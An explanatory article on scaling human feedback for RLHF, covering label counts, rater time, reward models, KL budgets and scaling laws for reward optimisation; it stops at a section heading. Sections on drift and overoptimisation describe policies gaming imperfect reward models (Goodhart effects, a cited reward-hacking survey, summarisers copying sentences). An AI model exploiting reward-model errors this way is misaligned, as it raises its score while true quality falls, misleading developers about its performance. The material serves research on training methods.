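# Scaling human feedback to larger, open-ended tasks: how many labels, when to collect them and how to keep them current

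## What human feedback is and where its costs lie

Human feedback means people's judgements of an AI system's outputs, which developers use to train the system. They rely on it for goals that people can recognise but not write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip by a simulated robot. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early experiments applied it to video games and simulated robots, and ChatGPT made it famous. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF is now one of three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into a usable product, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

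People are slower and more expensive than computers. What a project can train therefore depends on how many judgements it needs, how long each takes, and how many of them people can make at once.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who has read the post can usually say which of two summaries is better. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and it predicts readers' choices poorly. It matched their choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human writers, and about 50% of the time, the same as chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

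### The feedback loop

Stiennon and colleagues began with a language model that they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. The model being trained, viewed as a rule that produces outputs, is called the policy. They then repeated the following steps.

1. The policy and some other sources, including the original human writers, supplied several summaries of the same post.
2. A person, the rater, read two of them and chose the better one. Each recorded judgement is a label, and a label that picks the better of two outputs is a comparison.
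3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the predicted quality of a summary.
4. The policy wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

The researchers could then collect comparisons on the improved policy's summaries and repeat the process. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained with human feedback, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation.

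Raters compare outputs instead of grading them because comparison is easier to do consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found this when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. But a comparison gives only a winner, and the policy needs a score. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

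P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in the same way.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 1. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, fitting pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order. A single label is weak evidence because people disagree. In the summary project, two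 raters agreed on the better summary 72% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

### Why training needs a reward model

Training uses a reward model because there are too many outputs for people to score directly. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons in all, while a single training run of the policy used a million scored summaries. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

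Computers have since become faster, while people still rate at about the same speed. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model in 60 steps, scoring 1,024 fresh responses at each step. The total was 61,440 responses in about three hours, or between five and six a second. A person who spent one minute on each would need 1,024 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work, and a second run with different settings would produce another 61,440 new responses to rate. Yin and colleagues scored many such runs with one existing reward model.

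Human labels are used to train a scoring model, which then does most of the scoring. The drawback is that the policy trains against an estimate of human judgement that people have checked on only a small sample of outputs.

### Drift and overoptimisation

Training changes what the policy writes, so its outputs gradually stop resembling the ones that raters saw. Researchers usually measure this drift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each output sampled from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that once chose evenly between two replies and now picks the first 90% of the time has a divergence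 of about 0.37.

Developers also use the same quantity to keep the model from moving too far from the original during training. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the log ratio from each summary's score, so a summary that the original model would almost never have written needed a much higher score to make up for the penalty. A project can also set a fixed limit on the total divergence, called a divergence budget.

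The brake guards against overoptimisation, which is training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert separates it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher reward-model scores on new examples too, but those scores are an imperfect measure of the quality that training is meant to improve.

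A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how hard training against a flawed reward model can make outputs worse. A model can give three replies, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, so average acceptability is 0.74. The reward model correctly ranks the first reply above the second, but wrongly ranks the third highest. It looks sound on a sample of ordinary outputs because the third reply almost never appears. Light training against this reward model helps, but hard training moves nearly all the probability to the third reply, and average acceptability drops towards 0.4.

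Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Real labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a simulated rater: a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised against those. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

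true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score climbs at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that value of d, or four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a similar shape, d(α − β log d), but used up far more divergence to reach the same point.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall in quality with human raters instead of a simulated one. They trained several policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strength for moving away from the starting model, and asked raters to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes the same problem with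 a learned reward model for helpfulness, which hurt performance on complex reasoning. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes.

Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always do harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs perfectly, so optimising against it is harmless. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that training pushes towards. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore gives limited assurance about how far a model can safely be trained against it.

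### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers use "open-ended" for two different things, and each strains the supply of human judgement in its own way.

An open-ended task has no single checkable right answer. A program can check code by running it, or a mathematical result by comparing it with a reference. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that the quality of a recommendation or an explanation has several dimensions, such as factuality, completeness and style. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that many different answers may be valid, and that each may meet only part of the request.

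Training on checkable answers does not prepare a model well for open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues trained a model twice on the same questions, which came from many subjects and all had reference answers. One run used a program that checked the final answer, and the other used a reward model that never saw the reference answers. The two runs scored within 1.5 points of each other in mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the win rate was 35% with the checker and 48% with the reward model, and it rose to 61% when the training questions were themselves open-ended. Another language model judged that test, so the win rates measure human preferences only indirectly.

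An open-ended search is meant to keep producing new kinds of output without a fixed end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it in terms of an observer who keeps trying to predict what comes next. The outputs must be novel, meaning that however much the observer has seen, some later output will be harder to predict than the ones before it. They must also be learnable, meaning that a longer history makes any given output easier to predict. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and is no longer surprised. If someone keeps switching it arbitrarily between unrelated channels, its output isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended to a student of aerospace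 engineering, but not to a mouse, which could never understand the designs, or to an alien who already knew them all.

In practice, an open-ended task mostly makes each label take longer, because the rater has more to read and weigh. An open-ended search has no fixed limit on the number of labels it needs, because each new kind of output may need a judgement that nobody has made before.

### Labels, hours and days

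The cost of human feedback depends on the number of labels, the human time each label takes, and the time from the first label to the last.

The time needed per label varies widely. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips one or two seconds long, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of rater hours. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, more than twenty times as long as in the clip study, though the summaries were only a few dozen words long. The comparisons took longer partly because raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post.

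Elapsed time depends on what can happen side by side. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), a mathematical study of learning from comparisons, states the structure exactly. In each round the learner commits to a batch of comparisons, people can make all of them in parallel, and the next batch has to wait until every result is in. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) plans human evaluations in the same way, with a fixed number of rounds and a budget for each. As a rough guide,

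elapsed time = (labels × time per label) / raters working at once + (rounds − 1) × wait between rounds

The wait covers whatever must happen before the next batch exists, such as retraining the policy and generating new outputs.

Suppose a team wants 6,000 comparisons from raters who work six hours a day. Each comparison takes one minute for short replies and 30 minutes for long reports. The team can collect everything in one round, or in ten rounds with two working days of retraining between rounds.

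| What raters compare | Rounds | Rater hours | Working days, 20 raters | Working days, 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Short replies | 10 | 100 | 19 | 18 |
| Long reports | 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Long reports | 10 | 3,000 | 43 | 30.5 |

Every row has the same number of labels, but the time ranges from under a day to more than eight weeks. Hiring more raters halves the wait for long reports in a single round, but barely shortens it for short replies in ten rounds, where retraining takes 18 of the 19 days. Choosing between offline, batched and online collection means deciding whether the extra rounds are worth having.

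Real schedules are less flexible than the formula assumes, because raters aren't always available on demand. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with one of the smaller contracts costing around $500,000. Buyers have to book mathematics or coding raters weeks ahead. A team that decides midway to postpone a batch until its model has improved may be unable to, because the company has already allocated its workforce.

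## Estimating how many labels a task needs

The number of labels a task needs depends mostly on how hard it is to learn what people prefer. A harder task does not always need more labels, because a behaviour can be difficult to perform but easy to recognise. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, while a project that collected 60,000 labels for summarising news articles ended up with a model that mostly copied sentences.

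No formula gives the number of labels needed to train a large neural network on a task. A planner can start from past projects and adjust for the differences, but only a pilot on the task itself gives an estimate reliable enough to base a budget on.

### What past projects used

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks. The resulting agents performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program receives the task's true score. They used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. The agents improved a great deal on most of the games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some. Labelling took 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task. At the US minimum wage, five hours of labelling cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

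Agents also used human feedback to learn behaviours that had no score. One robot learned to do backflips with less than an hour of human time. A second robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in a driving game learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

To measure how much human error reduces the usefulness of labels, Christiano and colleagues repeated the robot and Atari experiments with a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, real labels were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. On most Atari games, real labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, so replacing each simulated label would take roughly 1.7 real ones. People did better than the simulation in a few cases. In the driving game, for example, they rewarded any progress towards overtaking a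 car, which gave the agent more to learn from than the game's own score. Each human result comes from a single training run, so these ratios are rough. A planner who has only simulated results should allow for up to twice as many human labels.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters read a short excerpt from a book and chose the best of four continuations, looking for positive, happy writing in one task and vivid description in another. People preferred the models trained on 5,000 labels to the original 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for description. Against models trained on 20,000 labels, the 5,000-label models won 48% and 47% of the time, so the extra 15,000 labels made almost no difference, and results got worse only with fewer than 5,000.

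A simulated version of the positive-writing task, in which a program rated the text for sentiment, needed far more labels. It took 20,000 to 60,000 to raise the sentiment score nearly as high as direct optimisation could. The simulation used a smaller language model, but its goal was also stricter, because getting close to the best possible score takes more labels than producing text that people like.

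Summarisation gave a less tidy result. The table shows average ROUGE scores and the outcome of human votes between models.

| Labels | ROUGE, Reddit posts | ROUGE, news articles | Votes for the 60,000-label model over this one, Reddit | Same, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10.1 | 29.6 | 79% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |

Ziegler and colleagues report significant gains up to 60,000 labels on both Reddit posts and news articles. Scores rose with more labels on Reddit posts, but on news articles the model with the fewest labels scored highest. Human votes didn't consistently favor models with more labels either. Training runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human raters was expensive, so these results can't show where more labels stop helping.

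The models also learned to copy from the source, and more labels from the same raters would not have fixed this. The 60,000-label models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, yet raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

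In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional world without falling off its edge. Raters watched short clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They made 700 of these sketches in 10 hours of human time, but performance levelled off after about 250. Something other than the number of sketches was probably limiting the agent by then, since even the full system collected only two of the three apples on average. The sketches took much less human time than the 160 hours people spent exploring the world so that the team could build a learned simulator of it.

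Reward models for general-purpose assistants use more labels, usually tens of thousands. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs of answers, about 50,000 of them from two public collections of human judgements. *EnGRICH* (2026) used 60,000 pairs, with human-derived critiques for 12,000 of them. *RightDiff* (2026) trained on 55,000 pairs from a pool of about 109,000. A single narrow task can also need many labels. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people just for explanations that accompany a piece of text.

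Some totals are far larger. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs and kept 26 million, most of them labelled by machine. Their tests suggest that most of these pairs weren't needed for a good result. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs instead gave no improvement over the starting model.

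### Why the counts do not form a growth curve

It is tempting to line these numbers up by difficulty and read off a trend. The projects differ in too many ways for that.

| Task | What one label was | What the system had already learned | Labels | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Choice between two short clips | Nothing | 700 | Nearly matched training on the true score |
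| Atari games | Choice between two short clips | Nothing | 5,500 | Mixed, depending on the game |
| Continuing a book excerpt | Best of four texts | General English | 5,000 | As good as 20,000 |
| Summarising | Best of four texts | General English | 15,000–60,000 | No clear levelling-off point |
| Collecting apples | Curve drawn over a clip | How the world responds to actions | About 250 | As good as 700 |

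Most published counts are of the labels a team collected, which may be far more than it needed. For example, nobody reports trying to train the backflip with 300 comparisons. To find where the benefit of more labels levels off, researchers have to train on several amounts of data. Such experiments are less common because each amount requires another round of training and testing.

Labels also differ greatly in how much information they contain. Each sketch in the apple experiment recorded about 35 separate reward values, so 250 sketches contained nearly 9,000. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked people to write 50 to 250 words about each answer. It covers 81,642 answers, each judged by three to five people, which makes at least about 245,000 written judgements. By contrast, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) collected accepted and rejected answers for only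 2,243 prompts, while its preference-training stage used 195,123 examples.

Better labels can reduce the number a task needs. Liu and colleagues had the same people check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the resulting reward model improved by 0.4 points. When they also had detailed guidelines, a search engine and other tools, it improved by 3.2 points. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between raters to estimate how strong each preference was, and matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair, so this may not save any human time. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people pick the best answer from a larger group when labels are scarce, because the model then learns more from each choice.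 A planner can therefore use another project's label count only when collecting the same kind of label.

### What raises the demand

The number of labels a task needs depends more on how complex the preference is than on how difficult the task is. The true score in the robot experiments was a simple function of positions and velocities, whereas the reward model in the Atari experiments had to infer from screen images what was happening and whether it was good. This probably explains part of the jump from 700 labels to 5,500. *PrefMoE* (2026) found something similar with a robot reward model that divides the work among several specialised parts. The model's advantage seemed to grow with the structure of the preference, not just with the difficulty of the task.

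A task needs more labels when people want different things in different situations. Labels on English conversation give limited guidance about comments in computer code. The collection by Wang and colleagues covers 13 human languages and 14 programming languages, and each needs enough examples of its own unless preferences carry over from one to another. Repeated examples of the same situation add little. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat models that play characters on Instagram and its other apps. The team removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character, however popular, at 3% of the conversations.

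A long behaviour is harder to learn from because one verdict covers many steps and does not show which of them mattered. This is manageable if the quality of the parts adds up to the quality of the whole, which it often doesn't. For example, a robot that has to approach an object, grip it and then move it can do each part well but in the wrong order. *PrefMoE* found that reward models which score every moment separately did especially badly on maze navigation, and that cleaning up the labels recovered only part of the lost performance. In such cases, a different reward model may help more than extra labels.

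Rare failures can raise the number of labels needed more than anything else. If a failure appears in a fraction p of outputs, a random sample needs about 3/p outputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 outputs, that is 3,000 outputs, or 1,500 comparisons, and a reward model needs more than one example to learn from. Rahtz and colleagues had a similar problem with a rare success when they replaced the sketches with simple labels of good, unsafe or neutral. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The sketches worked better because they also rewarded the agent for getting closer to an apple, which happened much more often.

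Disagreement between raters makes each label less informative, so a task needs more labels. If two raters agree on a fraction A of pairs, and their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/(2A − 1). At 72% agreement, the level that Stiennon and colleagues reported for summaries, a task needs about 2.3 times as many labels as it would with perfect agreement. At 60%, it needs about 5 times as many.

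Teams often deal with disagreement by collecting extra judgements and throwing some away. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements that agreed best and dropped cases where even those were far apart. Nie and colleagues kept only high-consensus data on whether a chatbot should send a picture without being asked. But in tests by *PrefMoE*, a filter meant to remove bad labels made results worse on clean data, because it removed close calls that were correct and informative.

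Pretraining can sharply reduce the number of labels a task needs. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in a team video game, then built a reward model on top of that agent to make it run to one particular exit from the starting area. The reward model ranked more than 90% of test pairs correctly after about 100 comparisons, and it outperformed a reward model built on random features at every amount of data. Because it was built on the pretrained agent, it did not have to learn how to interpret the game from those comparisons. However, the comparisons came from a formula and the preference was simple, so human labels for a subtler goal would cost more.

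### A formula for the simplest case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how the number of labels grows when the preference has a simple form. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

For a summary, the features φ might include its length, how many of the main points it covers and how many errors it contains. The weights θ express how much people care about each. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so all the labels have to do is reveal the weights. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

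error in the weights ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and features. The formula counts errors in the weights only to the extent that the comparisons tested those weights. If the two summaries in every pair were equally long, the labels would contain no information about the weight on length, and the formula would not bound the error in that weight.

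The performance gap between a policy trained on the result and the best possible policy shrinks at the same rate, √(d/n), if the comparisons cover the features of good outputs and training is cautious, scoring each output at the low end of the range consistent with the labels. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

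Suppose a preference depends on 20 features, and 1,000 comparisons give an acceptable error. For a preference that depends on 2,000 features, 100 times as many, the same 1,000 comparisons would give an error about ten times as large, since √100 = 10. Matching the original error would take about 100,000 comparisons. The log term makes the increase in comparisons slightly smaller, 87-fold instead of 100-fold at 95% confidence. Halving the original error would take four times as many comparisons, or about 400,000. Collecting 100,000 comparisons takes 111 hours at four seconds each and almost 17,000 hours at ten minutes each.

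The formula supports the idea that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of separate things people care about. It can't tell us how many labels a large neural network needs, because several of its assumptions fail in that case.

In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Nobody knows the right value of d either, but it is clearly not the number of parameters. Ziegler and colleagues taught a writing style to a model with 774 million parameters using 5,000 labels, or about 155,000 parameters per label. Presumably pretraining had already given the model features close to the ones that people were judging.

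The true preference may not be a weighted sum of the network's features, in which case some error remains however many labels a team collects. Raters may also share a bias, as they did when they rewarded copied sentences. The formula models mistakes as random noise that averages out, but a shared bias does not average out.

Coverage is the most serious problem, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that raters have never seen. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with only four actions, in which the policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward. It falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many labels it has. Their cautious method avoids this, but developers may not be able to apply it directly to a neural network. They approximate it with a KL penalty.

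### Making an estimate from a pilot

A team can measure the unknown d by running a pilot. The following procedure is for a team that plans to collect comparisons of written answers, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Check that raters are answering the right question.** Three raters and the people who set the goal all judge the same 100 pairs. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose among four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% of the time on positive writing and 46% on Reddit summaries. A gap like that calls for better instructions before anyone pays for more labels.

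2. **Collect a random sample.** The team gathers 2,600 comparisons across the situations it cares about and sets 1,000 aside for testing. No prompt should appear in both parts. With 1,000 test comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points. With 200 it would be more than 6, which could hide the effect of doubling the data.

3. **Train on several amounts.** The team trains reward models on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 comparisons, with a few random selections at each size below the full 1,600. It records accuracy on the test set, both overall and for each kind of situation. A good average can hide one language or subject that needs many more labels.

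4. **Extend the curve.** Suppose the accuracies are 61%, 64%, 67% and 70%, and the team wants 76%. If each doubling keeps adding 3 points, two more doublings will do it, for a total of 6,400. Gains usually shrink, so a sensible range is 6,400 to 12,800. If the curve is already flat, more labels of the same kind probably won't help, and the team should look at the instructions, the reward model or the type of label instead.

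5. **Test the policy as well.** The team trains policies against the reward models from 800 and 1,600 comparisons, with the same divergence budget and several runs of each, and asks people to compare the results. If people can't tell the two apart, the accuracy target may be higher than the task requires.

6. **Add what the curve leaves out.** If the team expects to discard 15% of its labels, the range becomes about 7,500 to 15,000. Rare failures need a separate calculation. To collect 50 examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, random sampling would take about 25,000 comparisons, more than the rest of the project. The team would do better to search for those failures deliberately and label them as a separate set.

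The estimate covers one round of collection on outputs of the starting model. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their chat model and kept refreshing their training data with judgements of newer outputs. A team planning several rounds should repeat the smaller steps of the pilot after each one, because the improved model will make different mistakes.

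## What additional labels buy and when to stop

Once a project is running, each further label usually adds less than the one before. The best current estimate is that the improvement a set of labels can support grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling on improvement by only about 37%.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how far a policy can improve on its starting quality with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Extra labels are wasted when the divergence budget is tight, and a larger budget only lets training exploit the reward model's errors when there are few labels.

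### Choosing the best of many draws

Aouad and colleagues model the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks responses without knowing their quality, so their expected quality is the distribution's mean. The gain is the distance above that mean. About one response in 14,000 is at least 3.8σ above it.

Suppose first that every response would suit every prompt. The ceiling then follows in four steps.

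1. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons involve at most 2M different ones.
2. The labels give no information about any other response. Choosing one of those yields average quality.
3. The best imaginable result is therefore to pick the best of the 2M labelled responses, or an average one if all of them are worse than that. Real labels reveal only who won each comparison, so a real policy will do less well.
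4. The best of N draws lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm.

The fourth step needs a short proof. Measure each draw from the mean and take any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest draw is one term in the sum of the same exponentials over all N draws, so it can't exceed that sum. For a normal distribution each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), which puts the average of the sum at N exp(t²σ²/2). An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

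average of the largest draw ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the tightest bound comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side. That t is √(2 log N)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2 log N). Here N = 1 + 2M, where the 1 counts the option of falling back on an average response.

The divergence budget limits the gain in a similar way. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so a budget of K pays for a choice among roughly e^K responses. Putting e^K in place of N gives a ceiling of σ√(2K), which Aouad and colleagues prove for every method of training, not just best-of-n. The full bound is

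gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The quantity p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. It is a crude measure of how well labels collected on one prompt carry over to another, with p = 1 meaning full overlap. The table gives the ceiling when the divergence budget is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, full overlap | Ceiling, 1% overlap | Largest useful K, full overlap |
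|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ | 7.1 |
| 6,000 | 4.3σ | 3.1σ | 9.4 |
| 60,000 | 4.8σ | 3.8σ | 11.7 |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ | 13.3 |

With full overlap, a label added at 600 raises the ceiling nearly 700 times as much as one added at 300,000. Added labels lose value more slowly when overlap is low. At 1% overlap, having 500 times as many labels raises the ceiling by 84%, compared with 37% at full overlap, but reaching any given level takes 100 times as many labels as it does at full overlap. The last column gives the budget beyond which further training can't help. Each doubling of the labels raises this budget by only about 0.7.

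Aouad and colleagues describe a scheme that comes near the ceiling. Given M comparisons, it takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and chooses the response that wins most often. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses. The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, and log √M is half of log M, so for large M the scheme reaches about √(1/2), or 71%, of the ceiling. The best achievable result therefore also grows with the square root of log M, even if the ceiling itself is not exact.

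### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that the team chooses its pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. A team that already knew the best response could put it in the first comparison, and the choice of pair would then reveal more than the label. The proof also doesn't cover teams that use early labels to choose later comparisons.

Another assumption is that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about the others. Zhu and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that all responses share a fixed list of features, so every label helps to score every response. Real tasks probably lie between the two, because reward models generalise to new responses but there is nearly always a better report or design left to find.

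The bell curve is also an approximation. Aouad and colleagues checked four prompts and found that the scores were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### Testing the law with a simulated rater

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues generated 600 responses and paired them into 300 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label the comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

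They then tested each small reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The small model picked the best of n responses, and the large model scored that response. They tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gain, the gain a team would get if it stopped optimising at exactly the right point.

For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in gains across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80% for one in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M or M, but it distinguishes √log M from log M only for the two larger reward models trained on clean labels.

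For most planning, the choice between log M and √log M hardly matters, because under both, a project has to multiply its labels to get another similar gain. The two give different predictions when extrapolated. After a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 labels, another 500-fold increase would bring the same gain again under log M, but only 77% of it under √log M.

The pattern persisted when the labels contained random errors. In one set of runs, the simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and the √log M curve still accounted for about 95% or more of the variation. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning.

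However, this experiment involved no human raters or policy training. The simulated errors were random, so the experiment did not test the effect of biases that raters share. Full training can also move a policy to outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, but choosing among 8,192 of that model's responses can't.

The dataset grew by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the curve measures the combined effect of new prompts and their labels. More labels on the same prompts might help less. None of the test responses had labels, so if the theory were literally true, there should have been no gain on them. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

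### Earlier measurements

Gao and colleagues looked for a law of this kind in 2022, using the simulated rater from their overoptimisation experiments. More comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no clean formula linking either to the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance, whatever their size. A bound of 3.8σ for 600 comparisons is therefore not a forecast. The 2,000-comparison threshold isn't universal, since the game-playing agent of Jelley and colleagues needed only about 100 comparisons for a simple preference.

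In the same study, going through the existing comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the final score, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

A simple formula did fit the accuracy of reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For a reward model with P parameters trained on D human comparisons of helpfulness,

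accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point. Making the reward model four times larger adds about as much and may be cheaper when labels take a long time to collect. But a team has to fit its own curve, because the same formula did not work for the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Their learning curves changed abruptly between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and ones with a few billion.

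The gain also depends on how good the policy already is. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, although it did not overoptimise any sooner. Labels that greatly improved last year's model may therefore improve this year's much less.

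### When better or more varied data beats more data

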